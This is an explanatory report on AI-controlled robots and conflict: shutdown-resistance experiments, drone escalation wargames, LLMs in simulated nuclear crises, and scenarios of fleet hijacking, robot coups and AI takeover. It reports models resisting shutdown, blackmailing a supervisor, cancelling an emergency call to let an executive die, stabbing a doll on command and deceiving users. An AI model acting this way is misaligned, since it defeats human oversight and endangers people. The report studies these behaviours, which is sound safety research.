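In *The shutdown problem*, according to Thorstad's summary, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on. One of the proof's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad questions whether this holds once someone has asked the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A robot might likewise prefer to keep working in general and still prefer to stop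 on request. Thornley doubts that designers could reliably train an aversion to tampering.

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. In later work that Thorstad describes, Cullen and colleagues did this with simple simulated agents that collected coins in a grid. The agents learned to choose at random between a short and a long run, and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they got. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities, because such an agent will often choose the short run even when the long one offers far more coins. Some lost productivity may be acceptable for a robot near people, but nobody has shown that the method works on a robot in an ordinary home or street.

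### Language models that resisted shutdown

There is now also evidence from real systems. The 2026 *Technical Report* from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, describes a robot dog whose LLM acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulation. The physical trials show that the behaviour can occur, but with only ten of them, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%.

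The dispute over what such results mean is mostly about a larger experiment that didn't involve a robot. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen LLMs. The models were solving simple maths problems when they received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

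The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow shutdown. When the user's message asked them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate dropped to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over every other instruction. Models obeyed less often when the request was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and one model resisted in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction.

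Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* looked for the cause by running a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials under each of five conditions. It counted any response except immediate compliance as a failure, so a model that only looked around before complying also failed.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
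| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The last two rows are evidence against a desire to survive. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted most when it faced replacement, and should have resisted even after finishing its work. Google DeepMind concludes that the original instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked the model both to finish the maths and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible, without saying which mattered more. The model's written reasoning supports this, since it often raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle.

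The clarified instructions also stopped o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini from resisting, in 500 trials each. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant independently repeated part of the experiment. o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 trials with Palisade Research's original instructions and in none with Google DeepMind's version.

Other evidence fits self-preservation better. According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, Palisade Research found that models resisted shutdown more when they learned they would "never run again" afterwards. This need not contradict Google DeepMind's findings, because its models had received a clear order of priorities before they learned they would be replaced. A threat of permanent deletion may matter only when the instructions are unclear. It could also lead models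 to imitate the many similar stories in which a machine fights for its life.

Omohundro's argument remains relevant even if the behaviour is explained as task completion. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one commenter wrote that preventing a shutdown to finish a task is exactly the reasoning Omohundro predicted, and that a clear instruction only outweighs it in one case. Another distinguished a model that protects its current task from one whose training has given it a general habit of staying on. The experiments are good evidence that models protect their current task, but they provide little evidence about whether models have the general habit.

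Marshall is sceptical of comparisons with living things. A rabbit that flees a fox and a model that interferes with its shutdown both keep going, but a rabbit stays alive only because its body constantly maintains and rebuilds itself, so continuing to run means something different for software. Some resistance also can't be self-preservation. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which LLMs defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete a different model.

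The best current explanation of the maths experiments is that the models were trying to finish their task and the instructions left it unclear whether shutdown took priority. This explains why wording had a strong effect and why the models complied fully once the task was over. It explains less easily why Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to allow shutdown even if that meant not finishing the task. Ambiguity would still be a worrying cause in a robot, because people in homes and streets often give unclear orders. Someone who shouts "stop" at a delivery robot, for example, won't add that stopping takes priority over the delivery.

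### From avoiding shutdown to hurting someone

A robot that interferes with its own shutdown may still be unwilling to injure anyone. For example, a robot might value finishing its task at 10, count disobeying a shutdown request as a loss of 3, and count injuring a person as a loss of 1,000. It will disable its switch if it can do so harmlessly, because the gain of 10 exceeds the loss of 3. It will not push its owner away from the switch if the push would injure her. Experiments in which resistance harms nobody can show that a robot gives too little weight to disobeying shutdown requests, but not how much weight it gives to injuring people. Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Schlatter and colleagues' work, which concerned a single task in which resistance caused no significant harm.

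Other simulations have included a victim. Thorstad describes one in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and then threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. LawAI's commentary on Anthropic's tests describes a more extreme case. An executive who intended to replace the AI system was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the system could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, did so 94% of the time.

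These results are more worrying than those from the maths task, since the models chose an action that would have killed someone. But the scenario was text-only, Anthropic designed it to be extreme, and the models may have suspected a test, as Gemini often did. Cancelling a call is also easier than overpowering a person. The robot dog did have a body, but the resistance that Palisade Research describes was directed at the shutdown process, not at the person who pressed the button.

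Robots that cause physical harm on command are a separate danger from robots that protect themselves. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* reports on a 2026 test by a group called RoboHarm, which gave three AI systems control of a robot arm and asked each to carry out five dangerous tasks, 20 times each. One task was to stab whatever on the table was not bread, when the only other thing to stab was a realistic baby doll. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused this task all 20 times, but refused only one of its 80 trials on the other tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused once and stabbed the doll in the other 19 trials. Clumsiness prevented some of the harm in the remaining tasks. The results show dangerous obedience but are not evidence about self-protection, because nothing threatened to switch the arm off.

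No published experiment has combined a physical robot, a threat of shutdown and a person in the way. A useful one would replace the person with an instrumented dummy and give the robot an ordinary task, a clear instruction to accept shutdown and a harmless way to comply. It would then compare how often the robot used force when force would keep it running and when force would make no difference. If the robot struck the dummy equally often in both cases, poor control would be the more likely cause. If it struck mainly when force would keep it running, the researchers would need to repeat the trial after the task was complete to tell whether the motive was to finish the work or to survive. They would also need to vary the task and the model, and check whether the model believed the danger was real.

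The command log from an injury outside the laboratory could provide similar evidence if it showed that the robot had a harmless alternative but chose a movement it predicted would hurt the person trying to switch it off.

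## Do uncrewed and autonomous weapons make military crises escalate?

Armies already use robots designed to hurt people, so the main uncertainty in a military crisis is how the other side will respond. Uncrewed systems could make retaliation less likely, because losing a machine gives a government less reason to strike back than losing people does. But software that acts quickly or is misread could start a fight that neither government wanted.

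### The drone that Iran shot down

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Tension had been rising since President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. According to The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022), the incident could have led to war but did not, because the aircraft was a drone.

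Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets and then cancelled them. He wrote on Twitter that he had stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due to begin, after a general told him that 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, also quotes him as saying that a crew on board "would have made a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

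Trump's reasoning depended on Iranian deaths as well as American ones. If the general had expected the strikes to kill nobody, Trump might have gone ahead with them even though the drone had no crew. Iran may have made a similar calculation before it fired. An Iranian commander said afterwards that his forces had chosen not to shoot at a US patrol aircraft flying near the drone with 35 people aboard.

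Lin-Greenberg compares two other incidents, both from 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But when North Korea shot down an American surveillance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States sent a large naval force to the area but did not attack. Comparing such incidents can't isolate the effect of a crew, because they also differ in their timing, their location and the leaders involved.

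### The same crisis with and without a crew

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore ran wargames that were identical except for the type of aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing a planning cell at a US air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional American ally Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls on Katunian territory.

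The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and an MC-12, a small crewed plane, for the other three. In the MC-12 version, all four people on board died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan and could propose anything. An observer took notes on the discussion.

| Recommendation or concern | Teams that lost a drone (of 4) | Teams that lost a crew (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes in retaliation | 0 | 3 |
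| Military operation to reach the wreckage or remains | 1 (only "if easy") | 2 |
| Worry that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Seven games are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference in strikes would be surprising if it were due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever type of aircraft they lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that random assignment would give all three a crewed aircraft.

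The discussions suggest why the teams differed. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one asked where to bury the survivors. They still wanted to discourage further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force or a higher state of alert. An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off". But the teams that recommended strikes tried to limit them. One chose a single missile site and planned to hit it from friendly airspace, and another chose military hangars to reduce the risk of casualties.

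In the wargames, losing the crewed plane also meant four deaths, so the games could not show whether players were responding to the deaths or to the loss of a crewed plane. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 US military officers. The officers read a similar scenario in which the lost aircraft was either a drone or a crewed plane whose pilot had died, been rescued or been captured. They chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they responded more strongly to the loss of a crewed plane than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

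This is good evidence that American officers react less strongly to the loss of one drone. It is weaker evidence about whole crises, because nobody played Katunia. Escalation depends on how each side responds to the other's last move, and Lin-Greenberg's teams made only one move. Elected leaders might also weigh public opinion more than officers do. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) also raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way.

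A warning can also be less convincing without a crew at risk. Military Times reports that when players could send a crewed B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed one, they sometimes chose the crewed aircraft because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked for both. If a state's willingness to risk lives deters its rival, replacing crews with machines could make a first attack more likely but retaliation for it less likely.

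### More missions and more attacks

The restraint that follows a drone's loss could encourage both sides to take more risks. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that leaders may be more willing to shoot down drones if they expect no retaliation, and he found this in a separate wargame. In an earlier version of *Wargame of Drones* (2018), he argued that drones make states use force more often but help limit escalation during crises. He told Space Daily that governments are also more willing to send drones into disputes because drones are cheaper and have nobody on board.

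Even if shooting down a drone is less likely to start a wider conflict than shooting down a crewed plane, switching to drones can raise the overall risk if it leads to enough additional incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a wider conflict is 30% for each crewed plane shot down and 5% for each drone. If two states fly crewed planes and lose two in a decade, the chance of at least one wider conflict is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If they switch to drones and lose twenty in a decade, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

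This calculation treats incidents as independent, but they may not be. Officials on both sides might come to regard drone losses as routine, which would lower the risk from each one. They could also lose patience. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks to bring stronger responses, especially from a state with few drones, because each loss takes away more of its ability to operate.

A restrained response can also put people back in danger. One of Lin-Greenberg's teams proposed escorting future drones with fighter jets and threatened military retaliation for further attacks. If Katunia had fired at another drone after that, it might have hit a pilot.

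Drones could also prevent some crises from starting. Lin-Greenberg discusses an argument by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim that constant surveillance lets a state see an opponent mobilising in time to prepare, which makes a surprise attack less attractive. This benefit depends on drones flying near the opponent's forces, where they are most likely to be shot at.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows that commanders will order an attack on enemy lines when only machines are at risk. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported in November that Russian drones had defeated the robots. He expected the defeat to matter little because Ukraine was building tens of thousands of ground robots and could try again.

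The low price helps to explain this. Soha's *Ukraine tung vũ khí đáng sợ*, a Vietnamese report based on a Forbes article from January 2026, puts the price of one armed DevDroid robot at $26,000 to $29,000. Twenty-eight of them would cost $730,000 to $810,000, about a fifth of the price of one Predator drone. Few commanders would send 28 soldiers on a mission with the same chance of failure.

Ukrainian forces first used ground robots mainly to bring supplies and evacuate the wounded, but have increasingly used them to fight. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, including supply, evacuation and combat. In April, President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed 22,000 missions over three months. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side, and neither shows how many missions involved shooting.

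In the best-documented combat missions, a person controlled the robot from a distance. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports a Ukrainian army corps' claim that one robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days. According to Soha, its operator was hidden, and the robot left every 48 hours to recharge and collect ammunition. *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026) describes soldiers filling an old armoured personnel carrier with explosives and driving it into Russian lines by remote control.

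Autonomy has advanced further in driving. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a ground robot covered almost 20 kilometres in November with nobody steering. Its crew had scanned the route beforehand and could watch for mines and Russian drones during the drive. Following a mapped route is very different from choosing whom to shoot, so driving itself does not make this robot an autonomous weapon.

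Russian soldiers have also surrendered to ground robots. Mykola Zinkevych, a Ukrainian commander, told Kottasová and colleagues that in summer 2025 his unit had captured a position and two soldiers without firing a shot. The soldiers followed orders given through robots and drones that a pilot was controlling from miles away. He called this the first operation of its kind, a claim hard to verify. Soha describes a later video in which three Russians leave a building and surrender to an armed robot, apparently the first such surrender on film.

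These soldiers surrendered to people who were watching them through cameras. The operators could see raised hands and hold fire, and they could wait because their own lives were not in danger. Remote operation may therefore have made the encounters less violent than they would have been with nervous infantrymen nearby. But armies choose which of these videos to release, so the videos do not show how often operators miss an attempt to surrender or fire anyway.

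Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, much like tanks without infantry, but that they regularly save soldiers' lives. The war in Ukraine can't show whether robots make crises escalate, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war when these robots arrived in large numbers. It does show that an army with cheap robots will repeat attacks that would kill too many soldiers if people carried them out.

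### The Patriot engagements of 2003

Some defensive weapons must react within seconds, which leaves their crews little time to check the software's output. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, uses software to classify the objects its radar detects, and can launch missiles automatically or wait for an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar.

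1. On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot's software classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed that they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen.
2. Shortly afterwards the warning equipment in an American F-16 indicated that a radar on the ground had locked on to the plane. The pilot took it for an Iraqi air-defence radar and fired an anti-radiation missile. He hit a Patriot radar but injured nobody.
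3. On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

A British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad and that the plane's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising threats and had not covered false alarms enough. A person approved the launch, but with so little time and no independent way to check the software's classification, he had little reason to reject it.

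The F-16 pilot made a similar mistake, although he was flying the plane himself and chose to fire. His equipment detected the radar signal but could not show whether anyone intended to shoot. A radar can track an aircraft automatically even when its operators do not plan to attack, and this can look to the pilot like preparation for an attack.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the batteries could have observed friendly planes millions of times. Even an error rate of one in a million would then produce several mistaken engagements.

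None of these mistakes led to a wider conflict, because everyone involved was on the same side and could find out what had happened. In a stand-off between rivals, the same mistakes could have escalated the crisis by accident. A government that had just lost two airmen would have to decide whether to believe the other side's explanation, and its pilots might already be treating the next radar signal as an attack.

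People who worry about the speed of autonomous weapons often compare the danger of rapid escalation to a stock-market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the American think tank CSIS, mentions the corresponding fear of "flash wars". No authority can suspend a confrontation between hostile states the way an exchange can suspend trading while people work out what went wrong.

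### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the American research organisation RAND used a wargame to explore how such systems might affect a crisis. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia, where China, the United States and American allies had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. China relied heavily on AI for decisions but still had many crewed ships and submarines. The United States and Japan left more decisions to people and sent more uncrewed systems into the area.

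The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, describes the main steps of the game:

1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States launches a cyberattack to disconnect a Chinese aircraft carrier from Laoshi, China's AI system for supporting decisions. The attack has little effect, because the carrier is not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan hold a large naval exercise around the Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous operation. China watches but does not respond.
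3. On its AI's instructions, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans cannot see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
4. China begins unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks.
5. The United States and Japan send forces to hunt the submarines. China shoots down their uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft.
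6. The United States and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
7. China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdraw beyond missile range, and China declares victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said that it would next have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

Players used the autonomy settings as signals. They set a ship's defences to fully autonomous operation to show resolve, because no human hesitation would then delay the response. In step 2, the signal neither provoked China nor made it back down. But a change in software settings is hard to see from outside. The other side may learn of it only when missiles launch, and may suspect a bluff if it is told earlier.

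The attacks on uncrewed aircraft and the sinking of the cargo ship show how a series of minor losses can lead to a serious one. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that China may have considered the attacks on the aircraft low-risk because nobody was on board. But the attacks eventually led the United States and Japan to conclude that China's behaviour was unacceptable, and the target of their response had a crew. This escalation was inadvertent, since China apparently misjudged how its opponents would see the attacks.

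RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the steps above show the effects of misunderstanding more clearly. The blockade confused the Americans because they could not tell what an AI-directed destroyer was trying to achieve, and more time would not necessarily have helped them.

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considers escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger. The riskiest arrangement is the opposite, in which machines decide and people face the danger, because events can move too fast for anyone to intervene and each mistake can kill. But in the game, the United States and Japan used the safer arrangement and spent much of their time reacting to China, which decided when to escalate. A military that expects its rival to gain this advantage may be reluctant to keep people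 in charge of decisions.

RAND calls its work exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often such a conflict would escalate. Different players might have recognised the blockade as a test or ignored the loss of the cargo ship. RAND also did not run the same crisis with only crewed systems, so the players might have fought anyway. Lin-Greenberg's wargames included such a comparison but covered only one response. Repeating a game like RAND's with different mixes of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous forces would test both mechanisms together.

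### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In RAND's game, people played the states and imagined what their AI systems would advise. Researchers can now observe how AI models behave in a simulated crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examines how LLMs reason about threats and escalation. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers.

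The tournament had 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received descriptions of them but not the scores Payne used to rank them.

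In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for military targets in the disputed area. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes. The table gives the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
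| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Threats rarely worked, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of actions at the nuclear level.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak escalation score rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. The result is still a reason not to judge a model safe because it behaved cautiously in one scenario.

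Payne also included accidents, giving the simulation a small chance of replacing any action a model chose at the nuclear level with a more severe one. The simulation told only the model whose action had been replaced that the change was accidental. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes one turn before its deadline, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation turned them into all-out nuclear war, and the game ended before either side could explain or apologise.

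*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticises this part of the design. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which could only make the action more severe, by one to three steps. The 21 games had 46 accidents, which caused two of the three all-out wars, both in GPT-5.2's row of the table. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately. Claude's record of zero may also be partly due to luck, since a two-step accident after one of its strategic threats would have led to all-out war.

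This criticism weakens claims about all-out war, but accidents are less likely to explain why tactical nuclear use was so common. The models' instructions may have contributed. Claude, for example, justified a nuclear threat by citing its role as the aggressor and the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. The LessWrong post also points out that aggressive play tended to win, so models may have escalated because the game rewarded it.

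The wording of a question can determine whether a model will discuss a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of nine models in which two fictional countries compete for a resource. When researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused. All nine took part when researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model's choices in a game are therefore a poor guide to what it would tell an official who asked for advice in a real crisis.

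Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to a broader use of these simulations. In their view, wargames exist to study human judgement, and games between LLMs provide data only about LLMs. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which discusses threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, but express their doubts in private meetings whose records no model has been trained on.

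Panda and Reddie's explanation is plausible but hard to test without access to the training data. Payne agrees that researchers must compare models with people before using them to study human crises, and cites one comparison. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave LLMs and national security experts the same US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. This suggests that Payne's percentages would overestimate how often human leaders use nuclear weapons. It is also a reason to be cautious about relying on LLMs for advice.

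### How much depends on the weapon?

Some researchers think the debate overstates the importance of machines. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* rejects both the hope that AI will outthink human leaders and the fear that it will push the world into catastrophe. It predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining, and that people will still decide whether to launch. Lin-Greenberg, whose experiments found a large difference between drones and crewed aircraft, also denies that technology determines the outcome. The same loss can lead to different responses because leaders interpret it differently.

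The Cuban Missile Crisis supports this view. On 27 October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without authorisation from Moscow, killing the pilot. President John F. Kennedy still had time to hold back. He said the United States should attack the missile sites in Cuba if they fired on more planes, but he did not retaliate that day, and the crisis ended through negotiation.

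This argument is strongest for systems that leave leaders time to decide. Trump had several hours between the loss of the Global Hawk and the planned strikes, long enough to ask how many people would die. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide. If two rival navies both set their defences to fire automatically, the first exchange of fire could be over before either government knew about it. Leaders could still choose restraint then, but only after people had died on both sides.

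## Could conflict between people and robots become catastrophic?

A conflict between people and robots would be catastrophic if it killed people on a huge scale or if people permanently lost control of their own government. A delivery robot that knocks somebody over endangers one person, and even a naval clash can end after the first exchange of fire. A catastrophe would probably require a great many machines to act together. A shared fault or a hacker could make a whole fleet dangerous, a small group of people could use obedient robots to seize power, or AI systems with goals of their own could fight humans. The evidence for each of these dangers is different.

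### A whole fleet fails or is hijacked

Robots of the same model usually run the same software, so a weakness in one is likely to exist in all of them. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper, warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. Harm on that scale would take four steps:

1. **Many robots share a weakness.** The evidence for this is good. Security researchers have found flaws in commercial robots that would let an outsider take control of them. An attacker isn't even necessary. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.
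2. **Someone exploits it in many robots at once.** The attacker must reach robots that belong to different owners and may run different software. Vermeer and colleagues expect advanced AI to make such hacking easier to scale up, but they argue from what future systems could do, not from past attacks.
3. **The robots can do serious damage.** A hijacked car or large drone can kill people by crashing. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less.
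4. **The owners cannot stop them in time.** This depends on how quickly people notice the attack, and whether the robots still obey a shutdown command.

Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the roads and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. The scenario leaves out how somebody would obtain and load the explosives, which would be difficult. Blocking the roads would be much easier, since the vehicles would only have to stop.

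In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Neither this incident nor the security flaws in commercial robots shows that a person or an AI system can direct thousands of robots in a coordinated attack. The agents attacked computers, and a hacker who takes over one model of robot still has to make those robots cause harm in places he may never have seen.

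### RAND's "robot insurgency"

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise designed to find out how the US government might respond to a large attack. The researchers ran it four times, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

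In the first round of the game, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

The participants' advice depended mainly on whom they suspected:

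| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking China for help with a runaway AI agent. A wrong guess about who was responsible for the attack could therefore start a crisis between two states even though neither had ordered it. Participants also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

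Participants wanted to shut down only the riskiest robots, but they did not know which ones were in use, which were vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. Foreign companies had made many of the robots. A national register like China's would help locate robots but would not stop them. Some participants wanted shutdown switches built into the hardware, because a robot might ignore a remote command if the attacker already controlled its software.

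In two of the runs, participants also discussed what to tell the public. Some thought the government might ask civilians to destroy machines that could pose a risk, which would turn the individual right to self-defence against robots into a civil defence policy. Others objected that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Smith and colleagues wrote the attack and its success into the scenario, so the exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is. It also cannot show whether China would have cooperated, because all the participants played American officials. But it did identify decisions that a government would struggle to make during an attack, including an attack by human hackers.

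### People who no longer need soldiers

Anyone who seizes a government by force needs other people to obey orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots that obeyed whoever held the access codes would weaken this protection. A takeover would require:

1. **A large armed force.** Ukraine's plan to build tens of thousands of ground robots shows that a state can produce them in quantity. Controlling a city is harder than attacking a trench, however, and the RUSI expert Robert Tollast doubts that ground robots can hold territory without infantry.
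2. **Very few people in command.** The armed robots in Ukraine's best-documented missions had human operators, who could refuse an order. If the robots selected their own actions, a plotter would need the cooperation of far fewer people.
3. **Software that carries out unlawful orders.** GPT-6 Astra's obedience in the RoboHarm doll test gives little reason to expect software to refuse as the KGB unit did, though stabbing a doll is not the same as shooting at a crowd.
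4. **Soldiers and police who lose or stand aside.** No one has tried to take over a country with a robot force, so there is no direct evidence for this step. The robots might not have to win a battle if their presence persuaded everyone else that resistance was hopeless.

Plotters could carry out a takeover of this kind with robots that have no hostile goals of their own. They might not need to hack the robots, because they may already command them legally. The main uncertainty is whether the robots could do enough of an army's work for the plotters to succeed without the army's help.

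### AI systems with goals of their own

The remaining possibility involves AI systems much more capable than most of those that control robots today. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can replace human labour across much of the economy. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) examines how the law would affect a conflict with such systems. Their arguments depend on several steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each one.

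| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A system's goals conflict with people's | In tests, some LLMs resisted shutdown or tried to avoid replacement. Unclear instructions explain much of the shutdown resistance. |
| It anticipates what people will do | Cicero, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, persuaded human players to form alliances and then broke them. |
| It is strong enough to have a chance of winning | Salib and Goldstein class GPT-4, a model from 2023, as too weak, because people could switch it off at once. Newer models are more capable, but none is known to control an armed force of its own. |
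| Many systems join forces, or one controls many machines | Goldstein suggests that AI systems could begin with strikes and shared funds and later form police forces. This is speculation. |
| Fighting looks better than any deal | The support is theoretical and comes from research on wars between states. |

The essay *What Would Power-Seeking Misaligned AGI Actually Do?* questions the premise that an AI system whose goals differ from people's would use its power against them. A system that wants computing power and electricity, for example, might be able to buy them. Whether it would still fight depends on how it and people could bargain.

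### Why two sides fight when both will lose by it

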